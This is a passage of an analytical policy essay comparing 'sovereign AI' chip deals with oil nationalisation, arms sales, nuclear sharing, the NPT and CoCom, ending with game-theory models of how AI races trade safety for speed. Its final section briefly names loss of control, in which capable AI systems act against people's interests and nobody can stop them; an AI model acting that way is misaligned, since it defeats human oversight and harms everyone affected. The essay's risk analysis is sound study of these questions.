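The West managed without Iranian oil, though Mossadegh's advisers had told him it could not. Anglo-Iranian sued anyone who bought the oil, the British government backed an embargo, and American and British companies pooled their supplies. Iran's output fell from 664,000 barrels a day in 1950 to 20,000 in 1952. Over the same period, world output rose by more than three times what Iran had lost.

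In February 1953 Britain and the United States offered to let Iranians manage the oil industry, with Anglo-Iranian keeping only a share in a group that would buy the oil. Mossadegh refused. Encyclopaedia Iranica, relying on the company's official historian, treats the offer as a great missed opportunity, but it also quotes Mossadegh's fear that Iranians would have condemned as a traitor anyone who signed a settlement. That August a coup with British and American support overthrew him.

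Under the 1954 settlement, Iran's national company owned the oilfields while a foreign consortium ran them. Anglo-Iranian, renamed British Petroleum (BP), held 40% of the consortium, and five American companies together held another 40%. Shell held 14% and a French company 6%. Iran got half the profits, the same share Saudi Arabia had obtained without a boycott or a coup.

The largest change was among the Western allies. American companies had owned nothing in Iran before the dispute. By 1954 they had 40% of Iran's concession, all of Saudi Arabia's, half of Kuwait's and about a quarter of Iraq's, according to *Middle East Oil Crises Since 1973*.

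### OPEC, Libya and 1973

For the rest of the 1950s the companies set the oil price on which they paid tax. After they cut it, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in Baghdad in September 1960. The five countries called for the old price to be restored but did not publicly propose joint limits on production, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Iraq to the Department of State* (1960).

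OPEC's early gains were easy to miss. The companies stopped cutting the official price used to calculate taxes, though they did not reverse their earlier cuts. Because the market price kept falling, a tax of half the official profit took a growing share of the actual profit. Petrini cites an estimate that Gulf governments received nearly 70% of the profits by 1970.

The open break came in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi and other army officers had seized power in 1969. Smaller American companies produced most of Libya's oil, and one of them, Occidental, had no other crude for its European refineries. The government ordered it to cut production. Occidental's chief executive asked Exxon for replacement oil at cost, but Exxon offered only the normal price, and Occidental gave in on 4 September 1970. By mid-October the other companies had followed, accepting a 30-cent rise in the tax price and tax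 rates of 54% to 58%. Within months the Gulf producers had a 55% rate and Venezuela had 60%.

The American ambassador in Tripoli saw a "basic shift" of control from companies to producing governments. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Libya to the Department of State* (1970), he attributed Libya's success to rapidly growing demand, a closed pipeline, a shortage of tankers, the number of companies involved and the government's savings. Mossadegh had none of these advantages. Washington did not support the companies in holding out because it feared for Europe's supplies. A White House aide noted that higher prices would mainly affect Europe and Japan, and that this would help American firms compete.

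Producing countries quickly began taking ownership after that. Kuwait, Qatar, Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia negotiated 25% stakes in their concessions from January 1973, due to rise to 51% by 1983, but soon demanded more. That July, Iran took full control of its industry and made the consortium a favoured customer. In September, Libya nationalised 51% of nine companies' interests.

In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States and several other countries. Oil from one producer can replace oil from another, so the companies could supply the embargoed countries from elsewhere. Resources' *Forty Years Later* describes the embargo as largely symbolic and separates it from OPEC's price rise, which did the economic damage. Oil went from $2.90 a barrel to $11.65 by January 1974, according to JPT's *How Effective Is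 OPEC*. The pressure still worked on America's allies. In November the European Community issued a statement that was noticeably closer to the Arab position than Washington's was.

| Date | Place | Host's revenue | Ownership and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1901** | Iran | 16% of net profits | Foreign company |
| **1925–28** | Iraq | Flat fee per ton | Four foreign groups and Gulbenkian; no Iraqi share |
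| **1933** | Iran | Fee per ton plus 20% of dividends above a threshold | Foreign company, with a smaller area |
| **1950** | Saudi Arabia | 50% of profits | Four American companies |
| **1954** | Iran | 50% of profits | Iran owned the assets; a foreign consortium ran them |
| **1970** | Libya | Tax of 54–58% on a higher price | Foreign companies |
| **1973** | Iran | Sale price, less a 22-cent discount for consortium members | Iran |
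| **1973** | Arab Gulf states | Tax, plus the earnings on their own stake | 25% state ownership, soon rising |

Iran's oil income averaged about $1.05 a barrel from 1955 to 1973 and about $10 from 1974 to 1978.

### Ownership and American protection

Kuwait bought out its foreign partners in 1975, and Saudi Arabia owned all of Aramco by 1980. Abu Dhabi stopped at 60% and kept foreign companies as minority partners for their capital and skills. None of the three could defend its oil alone. In 1987, when Iran was attacking ships that carried Kuwaiti oil, Kuwait asked both Moscow and Washington for help, and the US Navy escorted its tankers. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States led the coalition that drove it out. Arab News' *How Aramco fueled Saudi-US ties* attributes both American wars against Iraq largely to a wish to secure Saudi oil. That explanation is much more convincing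 for the first war than for the second.

The Gulf states therefore gained control of their revenue without gaining military independence. Saudi Arabia still sold oil to whoever paid, and China became its largest customer while American forces protected the kingdom. If AI follows the same course, the Gulf could keep its security ties to Washington and still deal with both sides in technology. The chip deals are more restrictive than the oil trade, however, since G42 had to give up Huawei before it could buy.

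### Comparing sovereign oil with "sovereign AI"

American officials encourage the comparison with oil. When Jacob Helberg launched Pax Silica, he said that the 20th century "ran on oil and steel" and the 21st runs on compute. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) uses the same history as a warning, comparing the Western oil companies of the concession era with Nvidia and the cloud companies that now sell governments "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and models. Its evidence about the AI companies comes largely from their own publicity, including Nvidia blog posts from 2019 to 2025 tagged "sovereign".

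Yew and colleagues find that oil and AI companies make similar promises. Aramco called its business a partnership and presented itself as a builder of the Saudi state, and Nvidia describes its government projects in much the same way. They also compare how the companies keep control. Anglo-Persian turned arguments about who should run Iran's oil into arguments about how to calculate royalties. Cloud companies now offer encryption and local storage as "sovereignty controls", but they can still cut off a customer and may have to hand data to the US government.

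Yew and colleagues' most useful point is about what happened after nationalisation. Oil-producing countries still depended on foreign experts, because local workers had learned to operate particular suppliers' machines while engineering and research were done elsewhere. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in AI. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, and its NeMo software for building models is free to download but needs a licence for commercial use, starting at $4,500 per chip per year. They propose that governments measure how much transferable skill a "sovereign" project leaves behind, much as Aramco now scores its suppliers on training and research inside Saudi Arabia.

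Yew and colleagues concede that the analogy is imperfect. Oil companies came to buy something the host already had, whereas AI companies offer to supply something it lacks. Oil also exists only in certain places, while AI companies claim that any country can produce AI. They answer that a seller can also extract things, such as data, land and electricity. That is fair, but they concentrate on the years before nationalisation and so say little about how the hosts won. Company publicity also can't show who would win a dispute over a contract.

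### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike oil companies, which had to go where the oil was, chip companies can sell to any country with electricity, and the United States is by far their largest market. The Gulf mainly offers cheap energy, land and money, which are useful but replaceable, except while American power grids are short of capacity. Abu Dhabi's bargaining position is therefore usually closer to Iran's in 1951, when other countries could replace its oil, than to Libya's in 1970, when its oil was harder to replace. This favours a concentrated AI landscape, because the supplier can do without any one host.

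Data centres, like oilfields, cannot be moved once they are built. But a nationalised oilfield could produce for decades, while seized chips soon fall behind. If the UAE held 3% of the world's compute, seized every chip on its soil and received no more, its share would fall below 0.4% in three years, assuming the world total doubled annually. Because the host needs each new generation of chips, the supplier keeps its bargaining power. Kobrin's account of manufacturers therefore fits better than Vernon's account of oil companies. The need to keep replacing chips also favours concentration, or rival blocs if the supplier demands loyalty each time.

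Capital now flows the other way too. Aramco's American owners invested $400 million in Saudi Arabia and so had something to lose there. Today the Gulf states pay for much of the building at home and have also pledged money to American projects. Under Vernon's theory, Washington could change the terms once they had spent that money, which favours a bloc. But until a government spends its money, it can choose its partners, as MGX's stake in the Paris campus shows, and investing in several countries favours a multipolar landscape.

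Oil-producing governments did best when a newcomer offered better terms than the established companies. Saudi Arabia had Standard Oil of California, and Libya had Occidental. In 1957 Iran benefited from ENI, the Italian state company, which had been shut out of the consortium and offered a joint venture that gave Iran 75% of the profits. Chip buyers have no such alternative supplier, because Washington controls exports by every American supplier, and this favours concentration. If Huawei had enough good chips to export, the Gulf states could bargain as King Abdulaziz did, and several independent developers would become more likely.

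The countries that supply the chip industry, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, may be the best match for the oil producers. If they set terms together, as OPEC did, several independent developers would become more likely. Those developers might still be inside an American bloc, because the supplier countries depend on the United States for their defence. OPEC's members took about a decade to use their position well, and they needed a tight market and a government willing to go first.

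## What arms sales and nuclear sharing did to alliances

Arms buyers resemble chip buyers more than oil producers do, because both depend on the goods they import. A fighter jet needs spare parts, munitions and software updates for 30 years or more, and the government that approved the sale can withhold all of them. Nuclear power plants need fuel, which few countries make. Suppliers have used both kinds of dependence to keep partners loyal, with mixed results. A few dependent partners became nuclear powers anyway.

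### The trade of autonomy for security

In his 1991 article *Alliances and Asymmetry*, the political scientist James Morrow proposed an explanation for why a strong state would protect a weak one that adds little to its strength. He assumed that states want both security, the ability to preserve what they like about the status quo, and autonomy, the freedom to change what they dislike. A weak state under threat lacks security, but it can gain some by giving up autonomy, for example by letting its protector use a port or by following its protector's foreign policy. The strong state has security to spare and gains freedom to act abroad in return.

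Suppose a small state gives a larger state's navy exclusive use of a port in return for protection. The small state loses 5 units of value by giving up the port, and the larger state gains 20. The protection is worth 50 units to the small state, and the larger state loses 8 by providing it. Overall, the small state gains 45 and the larger state gains 12, so both want the alliance. If the small state later builds a strong army and values the protection at only 4, it will want its port back.

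Morrow examined 164 alliances. In the nineteenth century, 26 were between states of similar rank and 16 were between unequal ones. In the twentieth century, 62 were between similar states and 60 between unequal ones. Unequal alliances lasted longer on average in both centuries, as one would expect if each partner supplies something the other cannot easily get elsewhere.

Later work has extended the idea to treaty design. Turney (2017) argues that a major power uses a formal alliance to project its foreign policy, while the minor power gains a guarantee. Gannon (2025), in *Complementarity in alliances*, argues that a clear hierarchy helps allies with compatible strategies cooperate efficiently because it limits opportunism. The weaker ally's growth can undo this arrangement. Blankenship (2024) calls burden sharing "a double-edged sword" for Washington, because allies that can defend themselves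 can also ignore American wishes.

The chip deals fit Morrow's account well. G42 gave up Huawei and let American officials see who uses its chips, in exchange for hardware it could not buy elsewhere. The account also implies that the deals would undermine themselves if they created independent developers, because a country that could build frontier models without American permission would have much less reason to accept American conditions.

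### Egypt's change of supplier

Egypt began buying Soviet-bloc weapons in 1955, and Moscow rebuilt Egypt's armed forces after Israel defeated them in 1967. By 1972 about 15,000 Soviet military personnel were in the country. President Anwar Sadat wanted weapons that would let him retake the Sinai peninsula, and he thought Moscow was holding them back to preserve its improving relations with Washington. In July 1972 he sent most of the Soviet personnel home.

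Egypt still depended on Soviet arms after the expulsion. Moscow resumed deliveries, and Egypt fought the October 1973 war with Soviet weapons. Afterwards Sadat turned to the United States, the only outside power with enough influence over Israel to help him recover the Sinai. The Soviet Union then withheld spare parts and refused to reschedule Egypt's debts. It also stopped India, which built Soviet MiG fighters under licence, from supplying parts to Egypt. In March 1976 Sadat cancelled Egypt's friendship treaty with the Soviet Union.

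American arms arrived slowly. Washington sold Egypt six transport aircraft in 1976 and delivered F-4 fighters in 1979, the year Egypt made peace with Israel. For about seven years between the expulsion and the arrival of its first American fighters, Egypt struggled to maintain its air force. A country that took that long to change chip suppliers would miss several generations of hardware.

Soviet leverage was strong enough to damage Egypt's armed forces, but using it pushed Egypt towards the United States. Sadat could switch suppliers because the United States wanted him as a customer and could use its influence on Israel to offer him territory. The United States gained a partner that has kept the peace with Israel ever since, and it has given Egypt $1.3 billion a year in military aid since 1987.

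American influence had limits too. In October 2013, after Egypt's army had overthrown President Mohamed Morsi and killed hundreds of his supporters, the United States withheld fighters, tanks and helicopters. Egypt's military rulers did not change how they treated their opponents. They ordered 24 Rafale fighters from France in February 2015, and the United States resumed deliveries the next month. It had more success in blocking a rival's weapons. When Egypt ordered Russian Su-35 fighters a few years later, American officials threatened sanctions, and the aircraft did not enter Egyptian service.

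### The UAE and the F-35

The United Arab Emirates had long wanted the F-35, the most advanced fighter the United States exports. In November 2020, two months after the UAE signed an agreement to normalise relations with Israel, the Trump administration told Congress it planned to sell the UAE up to 50 of them for $10.4 billion. The full package, worth $23 billion, also included armed drones and munitions. The two governments signed on 20 January 2021, hours before Joe Biden took office.

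The Biden administration reviewed the sale and said it would go ahead, but wanted assurances about Chinese technology. American officials worried that Huawei equipment in the UAE's mobile networks could help China collect data on the aircraft. They also objected to construction at a Chinese-run port near Abu Dhabi, which they suspected was for military use. The UAE denied this but stopped the construction. It would not, however, remove Huawei from its networks on American terms. In December 2021 the UAE suspended the F-35 talks, citing technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and cost.

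Earlier that month the UAE had ordered 80 Rafales from France. Emirati officers said these would replace older French jets and were not an alternative to the F-35. Even so, the order meant the UAE could refuse Washington's terms and still have a modern air force.

Two years later G42 accepted much the same demand in order to keep its access to American chips. One reason is that the concession was smaller, affecting one company rather than the national phone network. Another is that no French company makes a chip that can replace Nvidia's. If this explanation is right, the UAE's willingness to exclude Chinese technology depends less on loyalty to Washington than on whether it can buy substitutes elsewhere.

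### Whether arms suppliers gain influence

In *Arms as Influence* (1994), John Sislin collected 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to change a country's behaviour by offering or withholding arms. Fewer than half succeeded. The count probably misses much of suppliers' influence, because a country that expects to be refused arms may avoid a policy its supplier opposes, leaving no attempt to count.

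*US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011), by Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li, found that, with limited exceptions, countries that received more American military aid between 1990 and 2004 cooperated less with the United States. One explanation is that Washington gives the most aid to governments it can't do without, and those governments know it. The finding counts against the simple idea that more aid makes recipients more loyal, but it doesn't show that aid causes defiance, because difficult partners in important places may get more aid for other reasons.

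If the same is true of chips, a large partner may gain influence over the supplier. The UAE's exemption in July 2026, after it helped in the war with Iran, is consistent with that. But most American arms aid is a gift, while the Gulf states pay for their chips, so the findings may not apply to customers who pay.

### Civil nuclear assistance and weapons programmes

Nuclear technology is a better guide to whether suppliers create new powers by accident. A power reactor produces plutonium as a by-product, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for a bomb. The United States announced its Atoms for Peace programme in 1953 and then began sharing civil nuclear technology in return for promises of peaceful use. The Soviet Union soon did the same.

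Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, compiled more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received this help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training for scientists or a research reactor, raised the likelihood. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. India, one of his two case studies, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

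Four critics responded to his article in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The most detailed challenge came later, in the political scientist Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Miller objected that many agreements lead to nothing, and that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed a nuclear power agreement but never started building a power reactor. He instead studied countries with a power reactor operating or under construction.

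Miller's data have one observation for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. In each observation he recorded whether the country started a weapons programme the following year, so that he would not count reactors built as cover for a programme as a cause of it. The last column of the table multiplies his rates by the number of observations.

| Country's situation | Country-years | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme | Number of starts implied |
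|---|---|---|---|
| **No power reactor operating** | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| **Power reactor operating** | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| **None operating or under construction** | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| **One operating or under construction** | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

Countries with operating nuclear power reactors were slightly less likely to seek the bomb than countries without them. When reactors under construction are counted as well, countries with nuclear power were two and a half times as likely to seek it, but that result depends on four countries. One of them is Iran, which had stopped work on its reactor when it began its weapons programme.

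Miller then ran nine statistical models that used three measures of nuclear energy, with and without controls for a country's industry, wealth and security. Nuclear energy was associated with lower odds of seeking weapons in seven of them, but he could not distinguish its effect from zero at the 95% confidence level in any model. In the model that counted reactors under construction and controlled for industry and wealth, nuclear energy was associated with 40% higher odds, and a strong industrial base with about seven times the odds. Miller concedes that weapons programmes and power reactors are rare, so the tests could miss a real effect.

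He found little difference in success either. Since 1954, four of the nine countries that sought nuclear weapons while they had an energy programme got them, compared with three of the eight that had none. Counting North Korea, which is hard to classify, in the first group instead of the second changes the success rates from 44% and 38% to 50% and 29%. Neither gap is statistically significant.

Miller attributes this to two political effects that offset the technical help. Reactors attract inspectors and spies, so a country with an energy programme is more likely to be caught if it seeks a bomb. It also has more to lose from sanctions, because it could lose the fuel for its power stations. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members require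 safeguards on what they export.

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. Training and research equipment give a country skills that it keeps, while a power station makes it dependent on a foreign supplier. Chips can have both effects. A data centre that an American company runs for its own customers resembles the power station, since Qatar would earn money from it but learn little about building models. A cluster that Qai's own engineers use for training runs is closer to a research reactor. By this reasoning, a country's chances of becoming a developer depend on whether its own engineers gain the experience, and the number of chips it hosts is a poor predictor.

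Miller mentions studies which found that competition among nuclear exporters can start a "race to the bottom" in the conditions they attach to sales. Chip buyers can't start such a race while Washington controls every supplier of the best chips.

### Guarantees and threats of abandonment

A protector can also reduce a partner's wish for its own weapons. Bleek and Lorber (2013) found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* that guarantees made recipients significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. They combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s.

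Simple counts are less reassuring. Lanoszka (2018) notes in *Atomic Assurance* that about 30 states have at least considered getting the bomb since 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of the United States' 14 NATO allies had considered it, but only one of seven Warsaw Pact members had. These counts do not refute Bleek and Lorber, because guarantees go mostly to countries under threat, which have more reason to want the bomb. The fair comparison is with equally threatened countries that had no guarantee.

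Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of West Germany from 1954 to 1969, argues that reassurance alone was never enough to make an ally give up the bomb. In his account, a threatened ally always doubts that its protector will keep its word in 20 years, so it wants both the guarantee and the bomb. The protector may therefore also need to threaten to leave. The threat works if the ally depends heavily on its protector's forces and believes that they will stay if it gives up the bomb.

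The United States was as committed to West Germany as to any ally. It stationed hundreds of thousands of troops there and gave West German soldiers physical access to American nuclear weapons. West Germany's leaders still wanted a bomb, and Gerzhoy shows that American threats and assurances together made them drop the idea. Gerzhoy counted 12 of 27 American clients as having explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection, according to Miller (2016) in *Article Review 50*.

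Miller thinks Gerzhoy left open how many troops or how much consultation an ally needs before it feels safe. When President Lyndon Johnson dropped a plan for a jointly controlled nuclear fleet, the West German government began to think about the bomb again, although US troops were still there. Miller also asks why allies did not foresee the threats and avoid starting nuclear programmes. He suggests that the United States had no reputation for enforcing its policy until the 1970s.

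Lanoszka raises a harder problem for Gerzhoy's argument. If fear of abandonment makes an ally want nuclear weapons, threatening to abandon it should make it want them more. He thinks allies judge a guarantee mainly by the American troops stationed with them, and that sudden withdrawals lead allies to start nuclear programmes. Once an ally has started, the protector's best means of stopping it is its economic and technological power over the ally. Even that works imperfectly. The United States forced South Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons programme between 1974 and 1976, but South Korean violations of nuclear safeguards continued into the early 1980s.

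All of these findings rest on few cases. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight 2023) discusses a study in which the political scientist Mark Bell tested the factors that earlier statistical work had linked to the spread of nuclear weapons. Bell found none that consistently explained or predicted it, though he cautioned that weak correlations don't prove a factor has no effect. Solingen and Malnight largely agree with him, but they put more weight on domestic politics. They argue that since the 1970s governments have mostly given up nuclear weapons when the coalitions supporting those governments wanted to join the world economy.

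Lanoszka's argument is the most useful of these for understanding chips. The June 2026 order against foreign use of Anthropic's models resembled a sudden troop withdrawal in that Washington acted alone and without warning, leaving allies to wonder what else it might withdraw. Several governments responded with plans for their own AI, but those plans need American chips, which gives Washington the kind of technological leverage that Lanoszka thinks works best.

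### Britain's Polaris missiles

British scientists worked on the American bomb during the Second World War, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Once Britain had shown that it could succeed alone, the United States became willing to help again, and in 1958 the two countries agreed to exchange weapon designs.

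Britain had more trouble with missiles. It cancelled its own Blue Streak missile in 1960 and planned to buy Skybolt, an air-launched American missile. In late 1962 the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt because of its cost and failed tests. Britain risked losing its deterrent because an ally had changed its plans, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan met President Kennedy at Nassau in the Bahamas that December over the dispute.

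Kennedy agreed to sell Britain submarine-launched Polaris missiles. Britain would build the submarines and the warheads, and it promised to assign the force to NATO except where its "supreme national interests" were at stake. The first submarine went on patrol in 1968. Britain later bought Polaris's successor, Trident, on similar terms, and its submarines still carry missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy.

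Britain was therefore already a nuclear power when it became dependent. No American president can stop a British prime minister from firing the missiles on a given day, but without American maintenance the force would decline over the years. Lanoszka contrasts Britain with France, which does not need American technology to maintain its weapons. Kennedy offered France a similar deal in 1962. President Charles de Gaulle refused, paid for French missiles, warheads and submarines, and took France out of NATO's military command in 1966.

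China's path was closer to France's. The Soviet Union helped its nuclear programme in the 1950s, then withdrew its experts in 1960 when the two governments fell out. China tested a bomb four years later. Britain in 1946 and China in 1960 already had trained scientists when their suppliers cut them off, and both finished the work alone.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The main legal barrier to their spread is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

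The treaty allowed the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons. All other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

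Proposals for an "NPT for AI" copy this exchange of restraint for access, but the treaty depended heavily on cooperation between rivals. The Quincy Institute argues that non-proliferation worked because the superpowers supported it together, and that this cooperation has faltered. Moscow had a strong interest in a treaty that kept the bomb out of West German hands, and Washington had an equally strong interest in keeping control of its alliance.

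Under NATO's nuclear sharing, the United States stationed bombs in several European countries and trained the hosts' pilots to drop them, while American troops kept custody of the weapons. Van Hooft (2026) reports in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* that China, Russia and some countries in the Global South say the practice undermines the non-proliferation regime. For the hosts, it was a compromise that gave them a part in planning without independent control. US-operated chips in Abu Dhabi have a similar status, since the host provides the land and an American organisation decides who may use the chips.

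The NPT lets members enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel under inspection, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the United States has tried for decades to deny these technologies to even its closest partners. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the main suppliers to ban sales of them to countries without such plants, but could not win agreement. The Obama administration instead put conditions in agreements with individual countries.

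The UAE was the first to accept these terms, giving up both enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) calls this the "Gold Standard". Taiwan later accepted the same terms. The UAE now has a nuclear power station built by South Korean companies, and buys its fuel abroad. It also secured the right to ask for new terms if Washington offered better ones to another country in the Middle East. The UAE bought advanced technology on condition that it did not master the most sensitive step fifteen years before the chip deals.

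CNAS (2026) credits treaties and American security commitments with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons so far, but sees new reasons to doubt that this success will last. The report's case studies are South Korea and Turkey, both American treaty allies, and Saudi Arabia, one of the Gulf states now negotiating for chips.

### CoCom and its evasion

From 1950 until 1994 the Western allies restricted sales of technology to the Soviet bloc through the Paris-based Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. By the end its 17 members were Japan, Australia and most of NATO. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. A member that wanted to sell a listed item asked the others for an exception, and any one of them could refuse.

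No treaty bound the members, and each enforced the lists through its own law. The United States wanted longer lists than the Europeans, who traded more with the East. Early on, it used aid to press them. A 1951 law threatened to end American assistance to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents regularly waived the penalty because they needed the allies. In 1957 Britain stopped applying a stricter list for China, and other members followed.

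Companies also broke CoCom's rules. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for shaping ship propellers, with controls from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. The exporters described them as simpler machines that did not need CoCom's approval. When the sale became public in 1987, American officials said it had helped the Soviet navy make its submarines quieter. Smugglers also moved goods through countries outside the committee. In 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of a powerful American computer that had been routed through South Africa.

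The American response to the Toshiba case showed that the threat of losing the American market did more to keep the system working than the committee's rules did. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio on the Capitol lawn, and a 1988 law barred the US government from buying Toshiba goods for three years. Japan tightened its export controls and raised the penalties for breaking them.

The United States sometimes demanded more than its allies would accept. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, claiming authority over foreign firms that used American technology. The Foreign Direct Product Rule that now covers chips is similar. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the order within five months. The Europeans could resist because they wanted the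 gas and the United States could not punish four major allies at once.

CoCom slowed the Soviet Union but did not stop its own members from competing with one another. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies sold more semiconductors than American ones, though Japan still depended on American forces and applied CoCom's common export-control lists. This is the best precedent for a bloc with several AI developers. Japan could compete because it had its own engineers and factories, and because the embargo restricted members' sales to the East but not their production.

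### Which conditions apply to chips

| Condition | Example | What followed | Does it hold for chips in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A rival supplier offers a good substitute** | Egypt in the 1970s; the UAE's Rafales | The buyer left, or refused the terms | Hardly, because Huawei has few good chips to export |
| **The buyer needs constant resupply** | Reactor fuel; Britain's missiles | The buyer stayed close | Yes, more strongly than for arms |
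| **Suppliers agree on conditions** | Nuclear Suppliers Group; CoCom in part | Buyers could not easily play suppliers against each other | Mostly, though through American pressure more than common rules |
| **The supplier cuts off a partner that has the skills to continue** | Britain in 1946; China in 1960 | The partner built its own | For China, yes; for the Gulf, not yet |
| **The supplier suddenly withdraws support** | Skybolt in 1962; planned troop withdrawals | The partner looked for insurance | Yes, since the June 2026 order |

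The conditions that kept partners inside a bloc mostly hold for chips, and two of them are stronger than they were for weapons. A Soviet-built MiG could fly for years on scavenged parts, and a nuclear warhead can deter for decades, but chips and models soon fall behind. A supplier's leverage fell sharply once a country had the bomb, because the hard part was largely done, whereas an American threat to withhold chips would still matter after a partner had built its first frontier model.

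The Gulf states also get protection from the United States, which supplies their chips. In Morrow's terms, they receive two goods for one set of concessions, so they would lose more by leaving. This favours a bloc, or a concentrated landscape if the United States doesn't ask for exclusivity.

Nuclear suppliers set conditions on how a country used the technology, and inspectors checked for a specific forbidden activity. The published terms of the chip deals mostly concern who the user is. G42 could therefore approach the AI frontier with Washington's consent, whereas no non-nuclear member of the NPT could get consent to approach the bomb.

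Close allies with strong engineers have the most to gain from this gap. Japan, South Korea, France and today's Britain are more like Britain in 1946 than like Egypt, because they could do much of the work alone if the United States cut them off. They might use that ability to get a chip version of the Polaris agreement, with a promised supply of every generation of chips and training runs that only their own governments direct. Such an ally would have a frontier model and control its daily use, but would still need American consent to build the next one. It would therefore remain inside an American bloc by the test of independence that applies to AI developers.

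## Whether more competing developers means more risk

A chip agreement of that kind would add another frontier developer, and other governments might ask whether this made them less safe. Catastrophic risks from AI include loss of control, in which very capable systems act against people's interests and nobody can stop them, and misuse or war on a very large scale, such as an engineered pandemic or a conflict between nuclear powers.

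Economists and philosophers have mostly studied loss of control, using game theory. In their models, competitors choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the researchers look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no competitor would want to change alone. The resulting percentages depend on assumed inputs, so they are useful for comparing cases, such as two competitors and five, but not as forecasts.

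### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

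A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ = 1, the weakest possible team with no precautions ties with the strongest possible team that takes every precaution.

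Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen 1/n of the time. The gain and the cost balance when se/μ = 1/n, so in equilibrium:

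s = μ/(en), and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams face a risk of 1 − 1/2, or 50%, and five teams face 1 − 1/5, or 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams but lowers it only to 60% for five. The table also shows the results when teams know their own capability and when they know everyone's.

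| What each team knows (μ = 1) | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| **Its own capability** | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| **Everyone's capability** | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The risk rises when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because they can tell when cutting corners would give them an advantage. A team that knows it is weak takes more chances, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

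Adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. A weak team will still cut corners, but it is unlikely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This exception matters only where the risk is already low.

### How much one more developer adds

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had stayed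 out, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

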